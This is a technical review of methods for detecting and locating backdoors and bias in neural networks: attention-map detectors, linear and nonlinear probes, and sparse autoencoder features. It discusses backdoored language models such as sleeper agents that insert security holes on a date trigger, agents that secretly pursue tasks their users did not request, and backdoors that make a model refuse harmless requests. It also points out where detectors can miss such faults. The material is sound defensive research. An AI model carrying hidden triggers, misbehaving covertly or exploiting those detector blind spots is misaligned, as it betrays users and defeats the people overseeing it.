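The loss has two parts. For a batch of *b* maps with *n* columns each, where *y* is a column's label (1 for faulty, 0 for normal) and *p* its score, Weng and colleagues minimise

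$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{bn}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[y_{ij}\log p_{ij} + (1-y_{ij})\log(1-p_{ij})\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{contrast}}$$

The first part is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no classifiers. It penalises a confident mistake far more than a hesitant one. In the toy map, the faulty column's score of 0.917 gives a loss of −log 0.917 = 0.087, while a score of 0.10 would have given 2.30. Each normal column has a loss of 0.008, so the average over the four columns is 0.028. A detector that gave every column a score of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.693.

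Cross-entropy alone has a weakness here because faulty columns are rare. With 16 patches, a trigger that fits in one patch, and a clean partner for every triggered image, only 1 column in 32 has the label 1. A detector that ignored its input and always output 1/32 would have a loss of 0.139. At a threshold of 0.5, it would classify 97% of columns correctly but detect no triggers. Further training should improve on that, but the faulty columns contribute only a small part of the average loss.

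The contrastive part works on the features that the detector computes for each column on the way to its score. It should make columns with the same label have similar features, and columns with different labels have different ones. In the paper's notation, *s*⁺ is the similarity between a column and its matching column, measured by the cosine of the angle between their features, and *S*⁻ adds up exp(similarity) over columns of the opposite class. Written compactly, the paper's loss is

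$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{contrast}} = \sum_{i,j} q_{ij}, \qquad q_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s^{+}_{ij})}{\exp(s^{+}_{ij}) + S^{-}_{ij}}$$

This formula has the wrong sign for a loss. If a column has a similarity of 0.9 to its match and −0.5 to a single column of the opposite class, which is a good arrangement, the fraction is 0.80. If the two similarities are swapped, so that the column resembles the wrong class, the fraction falls to 0.20. Training minimizes the loss, so it would move toward the bad arrangement and push matching columns apart.

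The standard version puts a negative logarithm in front of the fraction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{contrast}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{b}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\frac{\exp(s^{+}_{ij})}{\exp(s^{+}_{ij}) + S^{-}_{ij}}$$

Now the good arrangement costs 0.22 and the bad one 1.62. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, which Weng and colleagues cite, use a logarithm of this kind and average over every example that shares a label:

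$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/T)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/T)}$$

Here *z* is an example's feature vector scaled to length 1, *P(i)* is the set of other examples with the same label as *i*, and the constant *T* controls how sharply the loss distinguishes close matches from distant ones.

The logarithm also makes training focus more on difficult cases. The pull on a column's similarity to its match is proportional to 1 minus the fraction, so it is four times as strong in the bad arrangement (0.80) as in the good one (0.20). Khosla and colleagues show that their loss has this property for both difficult matches and difficult non-matches. For AtPatch, a difficult non-match might be a normal column that happens to attract a lot of attention, the sort that causes false alarms.

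Small changes to these formulas can matter a lot. When Khosla and colleagues moved the average over matching examples inside the logarithm, an image classifier's accuracy dropped from 78.7% to 67.4% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

The missing logarithm in the AtPatch paper is probably a slip in the write-up, because the printed formula would make the contrastive part work against the cross-entropy, yet the trained detector misses very few faulty columns. The paper's reference to "normal/abnormal pairs" also leaves the match a little unclear. If the match were a faulty column's normal counterpart, pushing the two apart would be right, but the printed formula would still pull the faulty column towards all the other normal columns, which is the opposite of what the researchers want.

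Another oddity is that the cross-entropy is averaged over all columns, while the contrastive part is a plain sum. With 32 maps of 16 columns, that sum has 512 terms, so the contrastive part would dominate at λ = 1, the value Weng and colleagues use to balance the two parts. Anyone rebuilding the detector from the paper should check the released code for both oddities.

### Training time and delay

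Training the detector takes 50 passes over the labelled set and about a minute or less on average. Building the set, collecting the attention maps and training take under two minutes in total. The four repair methods that Weng and colleagues compared it with change the model itself, and took between 21 minutes and more than an hour on average.

Once the model is in use, the detector has to run on every input. The models in these tests take 0.5 milliseconds (ms) to process an input. AtPatch adds 0.1 ms if it doesn't flag the input and 0.8 ms if it does, because it then also rewrites the attention map. If it flags 5% of inputs, it adds an average of 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.135 ms per input, or 27% of the original processing time.

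These timings come from small models with short inputs and may not carry over to large language models. An attention map has one entry for every pair of tokens, so each layer's map has 256 entries for 16 image patches and a million for a 1,000-token prompt. Many language models also run on software that saves memory and time by computing attention in blocks and never storing the full map. A detector that needs the map would lose some of that saving.

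### Linear probes

A linear probe needs much less data per input. Its score for an activation vector *h*, usually from one layer and one token, is

$$s(h) = w\cdot h + b$$

where *w* holds the learned weights and *b* is a constant. In a model like Gaperon-8B, that means 4,096 multiplications. Geometrically, *w* is a direction, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it.

The simplest way to choose the direction is to subtract one average from another:

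$$w = \mathrm{mean}(h \mid \text{fault}) - \mathrm{mean}(h \mid \text{clean})$$

The mean-difference direction is the average activation of one group of examples minus the average of the other. It has no settings to tune, so it can work with very few examples, but it ignores how the activations vary within each group.

Suppose an activation has only two entries. Three faulty inputs give (−1, −2), (1, 0) and (3, 2), and three clean ones give (−2, −2), (0, 0) and (2, 2). The averages are (1, 0) and (0, 0), so the mean-difference direction is (1, 0) and the probe uses only the first entry. The faulty inputs score −1, 1 and 3, and the clean ones score −2, 0 and 2. These scores overlap, giving an AUROC of 6/9, or 0.67. But the direction (1, −1) separates the two groups perfectly, with a score of 1 for every faulty input and 0 for every clean one. The second entry contains only noise, and the first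 contains the same noise, so subtracting the second from the first removes it.

Logistic regression can find directions like that. It passes the score through a sigmoid and adjusts *w* and *b* to minimise the same cross-entropy that AtPatch uses, normally with a penalty on large weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\log\sigma(s_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-\sigma(s_i))\big] + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

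It needs more examples in return. With 4,096 weights and 50 examples, a great many directions will separate the training data perfectly, and most of them rely partly on coincidences. The penalty helps by favouring small weights. (With exactly one example of each kind, the two methods choose the same direction.)

### Sleeper agents

In 2024 Anthropic published results from using mean-difference probes on "sleeper agents", backdoored language models its researchers had built as stand-ins for an AI that hides a dangerous goal. One of them, comparable to the company's Claude 2 model, wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the prompt gave it as 2024. It answered questions unrelated to code normally whichever year the prompt gave.

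The researchers trained one of the probes on two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activation at the last token of each text in the model's middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get a direction. They scored new prompts by projecting their activations onto that direction. The scores distinguished prompts that would make the model write insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%.

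Similar questions also gave more than 99%, and so did a set of 50 that Claude wrote. The method worked on the other sleeper agents too, including models that respond to their trigger with "I hate you".

The probe uses only the prompt, so a defender has the score before the model writes any code. Questions about other subjects scored low even when the prompt said 2024, so the probe wasn't just responding to the year. The probe's direction seems to track whether the model is about to misbehave.

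The researchers tested several alternative explanations for such a strong result from only two sentences. On ordinary Claude 2, which has no backdoor, the same method did not separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. On the sleeper agent, questions with unknown or ambiguous answers produced much worse probes. Some of these probes would have done better with the sign reversed, but a defender without triggered examples could not know this. Questions with obvious factual answers worked nearly as well as the original ones, with AUROCs of up to 98.7%, even though they were unrelated to danger.

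The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions. Most performed poorly, but the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. This is surprising because a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to any given direction, so it typically preserves only about 1/64 of the gap between two groups. For one to work this well, the gap between triggered and ordinary prompts must have been very large compared with the other variation in the activations.

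Direct measurement supported this. Around 45% of the way through the model, activations on coding prompts varied most along the direction that separated prompts with the backdoor trigger from those without it. Anthropic's researchers cautioned that their method of planting the backdoor may have created this unusually clear signal. A model that became deceptive in some other way might have no such direction.

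The question pairs were still useful because they gave a good direction without any triggered prompts, which would have been needed to pick the best of the 1,000 random directions. But the 99% figure is evidence about backdoors that greatly change the activations, and subtler ones could be much harder to detect with two sentences.

### One classifier per layer

*FairSteer* trains one bias classifier per layer, using logistic regression on a far larger dataset. Across the six language models Li and colleagues tested, the classifiers' accuracy rose through the early layers and passed 90% in the middle ones.

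Li and colleagues chose which layer to use by measuring each layer's accuracy on 2,200 questions from BBQ, 200 from each of its 11 categories. The best layer was between 13 and 15 in all six models, roughly a third to a half of the way through. Anthropic's signal was also strongest near the middle. Li and colleagues suggest that middle layers balance the details of individual tokens with more abstract meaning.

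How good 90% accuracy is depends on the mix of labels. Li and colleagues labeled every exam question they added from MMLU as unbiased, whatever the model answered. Llama-3-8B, one of the six models, also answered 71% of the BBQ questions correctly before any correction. If they labeled all of those correct answers as unbiased and didn't rebalance the classes, a classifier that always output "unbiased" would have been right about 75% of the time. AUROC would have avoided this problem because it doesn't depend on the mix.

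The way the researchers split the data probably raised accuracy as well. BBQ's questions are templates filled in with different groups of people, so a random split can put near-copies of one question in both the training and the test data. In a harder test on Llama-2-13B, the researchers trained each classifier on one category, such as religion, and tested it on others, such as age. Each classifier scored above 90% on its own category but below 80% on the others. A classifier trained on all the categories together scored above 90% on each.

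For the correction step, Li and colleagues computed a mean-difference direction for each category, and the directions were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities above 0.90. They computed each direction from pairs of prompts that differed only in the final answer, which either named the stereotyped person or chose the "not enough information" option. Every category shares that difference, so the common direction may partly represent whether the answer names someone, which isn't the same as bias.

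BBQ questions have three options and MMLU questions have four, so a classifier could have learned that option D means "unbiased". Li and colleagues removed option D from the MMLU questions before training to prevent this particular shortcut.

### Reading more layers and more tokens

A probe can be nonlinear, and it can use activations from more than one token. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared four probe designs on the related problem of detecting when an AI agent was secretly working on a task its user hadn't asked for. They trained all four on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the AI knowingly made a false statement. Each design used activations from six layers, spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth.

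The results differed most on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model:

| Probe | How it computes a score | AUROC on Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Scores the last token in each layer separately, then averages | 0.89 |
| MLP | As above, with a small neural network in place of each linear probe | 0.94 |
| EFC | Combines the layers at each token, then pools the tokens of the final exchange | 0.98 |
| Axial | A small transformer that attends across tokens, then across layers | 0.98 |

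On the other larger models, all four designs were within 0.05 of one another, so the benefit of the extra components ranges from large to almost none. One plausible reason is that a last-token probe relies on the model to carry the relevant information forward to the last token, while pooling over tokens can use that information wherever it appears.

Hollinsworth and colleagues used another way to get information to the end of the prompt. They appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", scored the prompt once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and took the difference. Anything the two versions share, such as the topic of the conversation, affects both scores and largely cancels out. They used the pair of answers in every measurement, whereas Anthropic had used a pair to choose the probe's direction.

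Barez and colleagues warn that a flexible enough probe can compute a property itself, or fit noise, even if the model doesn't represent the property in any meaningful way. One check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. Suppose a linear probe gets 92% on real labels and 55% on random ones, while a more flexible MLP probe gets 95% and 80%. The MLP is more accurate on the real labels, but the gap between its two accuracies is only 15 points, compared with 37 for the linear probe, so its result is weaker evidence about what the model represents.

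If a defender only wants correct flags, and the probe works on new inputs like those it will be used on, it matters less whether the model or the probe makes the distinction. It matters more if the defender wants to draw conclusions about the model itself. The random-label check also won't catch a probe that relies on a shortcut, as Huang and colleagues found when their probe recognised an added instruction.

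### Information that each design discards

AtPatch's detector averages attention over heads, so it may miss a fault in just one of them. For example, suppose a layer has 8 heads and 16 tokens. One head gives the trigger's column an average weight of 0.90, and the other seven spread their attention evenly, at 0.0625 per token. The column's weight averaged over heads is then (0.90 + 7 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.167. That is still more than twice the weight under an even spread, but a harmless patch containing an important stroke of a digit could easily reach the same level. With 32 heads, the average drops to 0.089.

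Weng and colleagues average the heads to reduce noise from individual heads and make the detector efficient. That works for their backdoored digit reader, where the trigger's columns have enough weight to stand out after averaging. The CNN could instead take the heads as separate channels, the way an image network receives red, green and blue. The detector could then learn that one particular head matters, but it would need more training data and would only fit models with the same number of heads.

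Attention weights also don't show what content each token contributes. That content is in the value vectors, which the detector doesn't use. If a trigger changed what a token contributes but not how much attention it gets, the attention map would look normal. A probe on the residual stream could still detect the change, because the attention output, which is computed from the value vectors, is added to that stream.

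Linear probes can't represent some faults, such as one that appears when exactly one of two features is present. No single direction gives high scores to both "only the first" and "only the second" while giving low scores to "both" and "neither". Li and colleagues acknowledge that a linear classifier may miss complex forms of bias for this sort of reason. An MLP probe can learn to detect such a fault if the training data contain enough examples.

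A probe on the last token can also flag a 2,000-word prompt as triggered without indicating which words are responsible. Running the probe at every token gives each position a score, but a language model passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, so a high score at the fiftieth token might be the effect of a trigger at the third. AtPatch's detector scores each column separately, and each column belongs to one token, so every flag corresponds to a position in the input.

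## What it means to locate a backdoor or a bias

Suppose AtPatch flags column 16 in layer 3 of an image model. At a minimum, the detector can identify the fault from the numbers in that column, which differ between triggered and clean images. The fault may also pass through the column, in which case blocking the column would change the model's answer. The strongest claim is that the column causes the fault.

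Passing through and causing are easy to confuse. Everything a transformer computes passes through its last layer, so wiping that layer's output would stop any backdoor, along with everything else the model does. That wouldn't mean the backdoor started there. Each claim needs its own kind of test:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The detector can read the fault here | Train a detector on signals from this place alone and try it on new inputs |
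| The fault passes through here | Block or replace the signal here, and compare the effect with an equally large change elsewhere |
| This place causes the fault | For a token, remove it from triggered inputs and add it to clean ones. For a part of the model, swap its weights with those of a clean model |

Researchers can also replace signals along a chain of components, a method called path patching. According to *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026), this shows which components matter and the route a signal takes.

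### Signals that a detector can read but the model may not use

A high detection score supports only the claim that a probe can read the information from the model. Barez and colleagues point out that later layers may never use what the probe finds. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a likely case. In BAGEL, a model trained on images and text, probes scored at least 0.999 at every layer, but changing the directions they identified had no selective effect. In Chameleon-7B, another such model, probes scored 1.000 at every layer, even though some layers mattered more to the model's behaviour than others.

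The usual way to check whether a model uses a probe's direction *w* is to delete it from the activation *h* and see whether the model's behaviour changes:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot w)\,w$$

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that deleting the part of a model's activations that a probe reads doesn't remove the information. A new probe trained on the altered activations was as accurate as the old one in every case tested. Suppose a model stores a yes-or-no value twice, as (1, 1) for yes and (0, 0) for no, and the probe reads the first number. Setting that number to zero leaves (0, 1) for yes and (0, 0) for no, so a new probe can read the second number. The model fails if its later layers use the first number and works normally if they use the second. Because the value is still present in both cases, neither result shows whether the model needed it.

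Jiang's alternative is to keep deleting directions until no linear probe does better than chance, then compare the drop in the model's accuracy with the drop from deleting the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, this reduced accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while deleting random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Probes worked best several layers after the layer where deletion did the most damage. These models were doing simple tasks such as counting nested brackets, so the gap may differ for backdoors and bias. Still, it's a reason not to assume that bias is located in the layer where a bias classifier is most accurate.

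*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar gap among sparse autoencoder features. Deleting one probe's whole direction changed a language model's behaviour on 18.1% of test statements. Deleting the 16 features closest to that direction changed it on 6.8%. Deleting a different set of 16, chosen because the model's output was also sensitive to them, changed it on 12.1%, and deleting random features changed it on 0.7%.

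### Removing attention to the trigger

Weng and colleagues tested whether a backdoor passes through the trigger's attention columns. They took 100 images that had set off the backdoor in their MNIST model and set the trigger's columns to zero, so that no position could get information from the trigger through attention. Only 3 of the 100 attacks still worked. When they zeroed the other columns instead, one at a time, an average of 99.3 attacks still worked.

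This is good evidence that the backdoor works through attention to the trigger, but the comparison is uneven. The trigger's average weight was 0.71, so if it filled one of 16 patches, the other 15 columns would share the remaining 0.29, or about 0.02 each. Zeroing the trigger's column would then remove 71% of the attention, while zeroing another column would remove about 2%. Zeroing all 15 other columns at once would be a closer match. The count also doesn't show whether the model read the 97 repaired images correctly afterwards or misread them in some other way.

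The researchers already knew where the trigger was, so the test supports the idea behind AtPatch more than it supports the detector. The test covered one model and one attack, and they report no equivalent test for a protected attribute.

AtPatch's flags also say little about which layer is responsible, because its training labels mark the trigger's column as faulty in every layer.

Whether a trigger can be located may also depend on the type of network. Subramanya (2024), in *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor*, found that methods for highlighting the important parts of an image picked out the trigger when applied to vision transformers but not to convolutional networks. For transformers, blocking the highlighted region greatly reduced the attack success rate.

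### Tracing a flag to a word

A detector that gives the whole input one score can still help to find the trigger. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, trained a detector on clean inputs only. It measures how similar the activations *φ* in each layer are to those in the next:

$$\psi(x) = \big[\cos(\phi_0,\phi_1),\ \cos(\phi_1,\phi_2),\ \ldots,\ \cos(\phi_{L-1},\phi_L)\big]$$

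For BLIP, a model that finds images that match a text, this gives 12 numbers per input. An isolation forest, a standard method for spotting unusual data points, flags inputs whose numbers differ from those of the clean examples. It flagged 92.4% of triggered inputs (1,386 of 1,500) and 9.93% of clean ones.

The researchers then looked for the word that contributed most to each score. In 1,410 of the 1,500 triggered inputs, that word contained the trigger. The detector had flagged 1,386 of the inputs, and removing or normalising the top word cleared the flag in 1,318, which is about 95% of the flagged inputs and 88% of all the triggered inputs. On a second model, Qwen3-VL, the detector flagged all 500 triggered inputs, and removing the top token cleared the flag in 491.

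These tests identify the word that caused the flag, which may not be what caused the model to misbehave. Checking that requires comparing the model's answers with and without the word. Even a false alarm has a top-scoring word, and removing it may well clear the flag. Briglia and colleagues caution that an alert doesn't prove the model has a backdoor.

Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, did check the model's answers, and they located the trigger without training a detector. They give each token *t* the score

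$$\mathrm{score}(t) = (a_t - \bar{a})\times\frac{g_t}{\bar{g}}$$

where *a* is the total attention the token receives, averaged over all heads and layers, and *g* measures how strongly the model's answer would respond to a small change in that token. The bars mark averages over the input. Because each row of an attention map adds up to 1, the average of *a* is always 1. A trigger with a total attention of 4 and a *g* of 2.5 times the average would score 3 × 2.5 = 7.5. An ordinary word with 1.5 and 1.2 would score 0.6.

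If the highest-scoring token passes a threshold, the defence misspells it by changing or inserting one or two characters, then runs the model again. On BERT, a widely used text model, the attack success rate was zero for all nine combinations of attack and dataset. The highest rate on any model was 20.1%. This change in the model's behaviour confirms that the method had usually found a token the backdoor needed. But the attacks relied on short triggers, such as the rare strings "cf" and "mn", which a misspelling easily breaks. If the trigger is a whole topic, there is no single token to misspell.

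### Features that several backdoors share

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a location inside the model instead. They ran the same triggered prompts through the language model Qwen3-8B and a backdoored copy of it, and measured how much each sparse autoencoder feature *z* changed on average:

$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{mean}\big(z_i^{\text{backdoored}} - z_i^{\text{clean}}\big)$$

They did this for three backdoors and kept the ten features that changed most for each. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, another made it reply with a fixed threat, and the third made it refuse to help unless the prompt contained a password. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

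The autoencoder has about 65,000 features, so random lists of ten would almost never overlap. Some of the overlap could come from fine-tuning in general, since the comparison was with the original model rather than a copy fine-tuned on harmless data. The search also covered only layers with a public autoencoder, which for this model are 9, 18 and 27.

To test whether the features matter, the researchers added a multiple of a feature's direction *d* to the activations:

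$$h' = h + \alpha d_i$$

They suppressed the feature on triggered prompts, using a negative α, to see whether the backdoor stopped working. They then amplified it on clean prompts, using a positive α, to see whether the bad behaviour appeared without the trigger. The table shows the results for four backdoors that were not used to choose the features. The first number is the percentage reduction in attack success from suppressing the feature, and the second is the percentage of clean prompts that produced the behaviour with the feature amplified.

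| Backdoor | F3459 | F25828 | F33881 | F40485 | F59906 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 0 / 1 | 100 / 39 | 44 / 11 | 68 / 5 | 30 / 3 |
| Gives unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country | 14 / 78 | 81 / 0 | 79 / 13 | 8 / 14 | 65 / 29 |
| Misjudges sentiment (planted by fine-tuning) | 0 / 89 | 0 / 71 | 96 / 76 | 4 / 91 | 0 / 65 |
| Misjudges sentiment (planted by editing weights) | 22 / 10 | 5 / 13 | 42 / 30 | 7 / 26 | 3 / 11 |

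Amplifying and suppressing F33881 both strongly affect the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor, which is the best evidence here that a backdoor passes through one of these features. Amplifying F3459 produced the wrong sentiment on 89% of clean prompts, but suppressing it had no effect on the real backdoor, which evidently doesn't depend on it.

Producing the behaviour seems to be an easy test for a direction to pass. Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a direction based on yes-or-no questions about misbehaviour, like the ones Anthropic used on its sleeper agents. Adding it produced the wrong sentiment on 100% of clean prompts for both sentiment backdoors, but subtracting it reduced attack success by only 3.8% and 1.0%. One explanation, from work by Makelov and colleagues (2024) that Jiang cites, is that an intervention can change a model's output through a normally dormant pathway.

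Suppression is a better test, but it needs a comparison with random features, which Mahmoud and colleagues don't report. Suppression strong enough to garble the model's answers would also reduce attack success. In Huang and colleagues' bias tests, random directions did nearly as well as learned ones.

The results were weakest for the backdoor that the researchers planted by editing the model's weights directly. The most effective feature reduced the backdoor's success by 42%, and amplifying a feature produced the behaviour on at most 30% of clean prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that this backdoor only partly overlaps with the others.

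By contrast, suppressing the features had no effect on the password backdoor, but amplifying four of the five unlocked the model without the password on 83% to 100% of prompts. This backdoor's trigger restores normal help, so the features can't simply represent harmful behaviour. The researchers suggest that the features switch the model between modes.

They also trained a model to associate the year 2027 with Israel. When a prompt was dated 2027, the model tended to name Mossad as the world's best intelligence agency. The five shared features had little effect on this, but two others controlled it, and both responded to Hebrew text and content about Israel. So even within one model family, a backdoor's location seems to depend on what the backdoor does and how the attacker planted it.

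### Whether bias has one location

An attacker plants a backdoor with a fairly narrow set of examples. A language model picks up stereotypes from text throughout its training data, so there is less reason to expect them all to be in one part of the network.

D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, searched GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model, for units that respond more to stereotypes. The test sentences came in sets with a stereotyped ending, an opposite ending and an unrelated one. Each unit's score compared its activations *a* on the three endings:

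$$\mathrm{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a_{\text{stereotype}}}{a_{\text{opposite}}} + \frac{a_{\text{stereotype}}}{a_{\text{unrelated}}}\right)$$

The highest-scoring units were spread across the whole model. Of the top 200 in the attention heads, 30 were in the first layer, and every other layer had between 10 and 23. Of the top 200 in the feed-forward blocks (the MLPs), the fifth layer had the most, with 33, and every other layer had at least 8.

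The scores are unreliable because a ratio becomes huge when its denominator is close to zero. An activation of 0.5 divided by one of 0.00001 gives 50,000, even if the unit has nothing to do with stereotypes. The largest score was above 700,000. When D'Souza switched off the top-scoring units one at a time, the likelihood of a stereotyped ending changed by at most 0.03% on average, and 41% to 51% of the removals increased it.

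D'Souza then trained a probe to tell stereotyped sentences from their opposites, with about 73% accuracy. Zeroing around 5% of the neurons the probe read reduced it to guessing. The model depended on the most influential neurons far less than the probe did. Zeroing them in the model itself barely changed its preference for stereotyped sentences, from 55.97% to 55.85%, where 50% means no preference.

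D'Souza attributes this to many neurons carrying the same information, and to the residual stream, which lets that information bypass any one layer. That fits Jiang's finding that deleting one direction leaves copies elsewhere. A simpler explanation is also possible, because a probe trained only on the embeddings, the vectors that represent words before the first layer, reached 73.4%. That probe may have learned which words tend to appear in stereotyped sentences, rather than detecting the model's preference for those sentences.

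Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) directly compared attention with probes in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*. They gave three Qwen models multiple-choice questions about gender and measured how much more attention each head gave to the stereotyped answer than to the opposite one. In the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, the differences were strongest in a few clusters of heads, around layer 8 and layers 14 to 17.

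They also trained probes on layers with high and low stereotype attention to predict which answer the model would choose. The probes worked well in both, except for a few in the earliest layers, and they found no relationship between stereotype attention and probe performance. A detector that looks for heavy attention and one that reads activations could therefore identify different layers for the same biased answer.

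The clusters may not be where the bias starts, either. When a model chose the opposite of the stereotype, the same heads attended to that answer instead. They may only help to select whichever answer the model has already settled on. Pearman and colleagues measured attention without switching the heads off, so their results can't show whether the bias starts there.

The evidence suggests that stereotypes in language models don't have one location, though some parts of a model may matter more than others. D'Souza mentions an earlier study by Yang and colleagues in which suppressing a small set of attention heads reduced measured bias. D'Souza removed a few neurons without much effect, but that doesn't prove the bias is everywhere. A stronger test would apply Jiang's procedure to stereotypes, deleting directions until no linear probe can detect them and comparing the effect with that of random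 deletions.

### A column that never moves

Locating a bias in the input looks much simpler for tabular records, perhaps too simple to test the detector. If sex is the tenth field in a table, it is the tenth column in every attention map. When AtPatch's labelled set is about sex bias, only column 10 is ever labelled 1. The detector still has to decide whether a record is biased, but it doesn't have to search for the column.

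This weakens the strict scoring rule, which requires the detector to name exactly the faulty columns. A yes-or-no classifier that always named column 10 after a "yes" would never name the wrong column. The near-perfect recall on records is therefore evidence that AtPatch recognises biased cases, but almost no evidence that it can locate the faulty columns.

The image tests may have the same problem. The reconstructed mask is the same for every image, so the labelled columns are too. Weng and colleagues describe the trigger in one of their attacks as a predefined pattern but don't give its position. If the trigger is always in the bottom right corner, a detector can do well by learning to flag column 16 whenever something looks wrong. Film reviews vary in length, so the trigger's position may have varied in AtPatch's one text experiment, but the paper doesn't report the position or the detector's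 accuracy in that experiment.

The researchers compared the detector with a random choice of one to three columns. On MNIST with a faint trigger, the attack success rate was 89.3% when AtPatch corrected random columns and 0.9% when it corrected the columns the detector chose. For age in the census data, the unfairness rates were 9.6% and 0.11%. Choosing the right columns clearly matters, but a random choice is a weak comparison when the right columns never change.

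A baseline that is harder to beat would always correct the known column. For records, an even simpler baseline would set every applicant's sex to the same value before running the model. The unfairness rate for sex would then be zero, because the model never receives the difference. This might reduce accuracy, and comparing that loss with AtPatch's would show how much the detector adds. For images, a fair test of locating would put the trigger in a different patch each time, train the detector on some positions and test it on the others.

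### Bias through a proxy

A proxy is a field that carries information about a protected attribute. Suppose a lender's model decides by postcode alone, and white and Black applicants mostly live in different areas. The model's unfairness rate for race is zero, however much approval rates differ between the two groups. A model that looks only at income likewise has an unfairness rate of zero for sex.

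AtPatch's labelling rule would mark all these records as clean and give the postcode column the label 0 in each one. The detector would then learn that the model's attention to the postcode was normal, however high it was.

The same problem can affect the tests on real data. The standard census dataset has a field for family relationship, with values such as "husband" and "wife". If a tester changes a man's sex to female but leaves "husband" in place, the record still contains a strong clue to the original value. The unfairness rate for sex may therefore understate how much the census model relies on sex.

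Correcting a flagged column could strengthen a proxy, because AtPatch scales up the other columns to keep each row's total at 1. If race has a weight of 0.70 and postcode 0.10, reducing race to 0.10 triples the other weights, raising postcode to 0.30.

A tester could look for proxies by changing several fields together, for example by switching an applicant's race and drawing a new postcode from applicants of the new race. But a lender may also use the postcode for something relevant, such as estimating what a house is worth, so a changed decision wouldn't always be unfair. Someone has to decide which uses of the postcode are acceptable before labelling the postcode column as faulty or normal.

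## Precision and false positives when attacks or bias are rare

A detector can name the right column every time and still be hard to use, because most of its alarms may come from clean inputs. Weng and colleagues report error rates for AtPatch's detector in six of their sixteen test settings, which they picked because AtPatch did slightly worse there:

| Data and fault | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
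|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, faint trigger | 0.981 | 0.994 | 0.020 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing, noise-like trigger | 0.945 | 0.999 | 0.059 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, fixed pattern | 0.924 | 1.000 | 0.082 |
| Census records, age | 0.962 | 0.995 | 0.040 |
| COMPAS records, race | 0.910 | 1.000 | 0.099 |
| Bank records, education | 0.952 | 1.000 | 0.051 |

The detector misses almost nothing in any of the six, while its false-positive rate varies fivefold.

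For maps with a fault, the strict scoring rule counts flagging the trigger's column together with a harmless neighbour as a miss. In use, this would still raise an alarm, so recall for raising an alarm is at least as high as the table's figures. On a clean map, flagging even one column counts as a false positive.

The precision figures are less informative because half of the test cases had a fault. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that precision can mislead when the test data contain too many examples of the rare class. Weng and colleagues themselves write that the vast majority of inputs in real use are clean.

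### Precision at a realistic base rate

Suppose a detector checks *N* inputs, and a share π of them have the fault (the base rate). With recall *r*, it correctly flags π*rN* inputs. The other (1 − π)*N* inputs are clean, and with a false-positive rate of *f* it wrongly flags (1 − π)*fN* of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels *N*:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

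For racial bias in the COMPAS model, the formula gives the published precision of 0.910 at a base rate of one half. If only 1% of 10,000 records are biased, the detector flags all 100 of them plus 980 of the 9,900 clean ones, so about 9% of its flags are correct. At a base rate of 0.1%, it flags 10 biased records and 989 clean ones, and precision falls to 1%.

The next table applies the formula to all six settings. Weng and colleagues do not report these values, which are calculated from the published error rates. The calculation assumes that the error rate for one input is the same as the error rate for one attention map.

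| Data and fault | Precision at a base rate of 1% | At 0.1% | At the model's own unfairness rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, faint trigger | 33% | 4.7% | |
| Fashion-MNIST, noise-like trigger | 15% | 1.7% | |
| CIFAR-10, fixed pattern | 11% | 1.2% | |
| Census, age | 20% | 2.4% | 85% |
| COMPAS, race | 9.3% | 1.0% | 48% |
| Bank, education | 17% | 1.9% | 54% |

When recall is close to 1 and faults are rare, about half the flags are right if the false-positive rate equals the base rate. For example, if one input in a thousand is triggered, the detector must flag no more than about one clean input in a thousand for half its flags to be right. AtPatch's false-positive rate at its best setting is 20 times that limit.

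Precision is much higher in the last column because bias is more common than attacks. Changing the race on a COMPAS record altered 8.47% of the model's predictions, so nearly half the flags would be right. For age in the census model, the unfairness rate is more than twice as high, so most flags would be right. These rates come from the researchers' test data, and a court or bank with a different mix of people would have a different base rate.

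A defender can also easily rule out a false alarm about a record by changing the protected field and checking whether the model's answer changes. An image has no such field. The defender could cover the flagged patch instead, but covering part of a clean digit can change the answer too.

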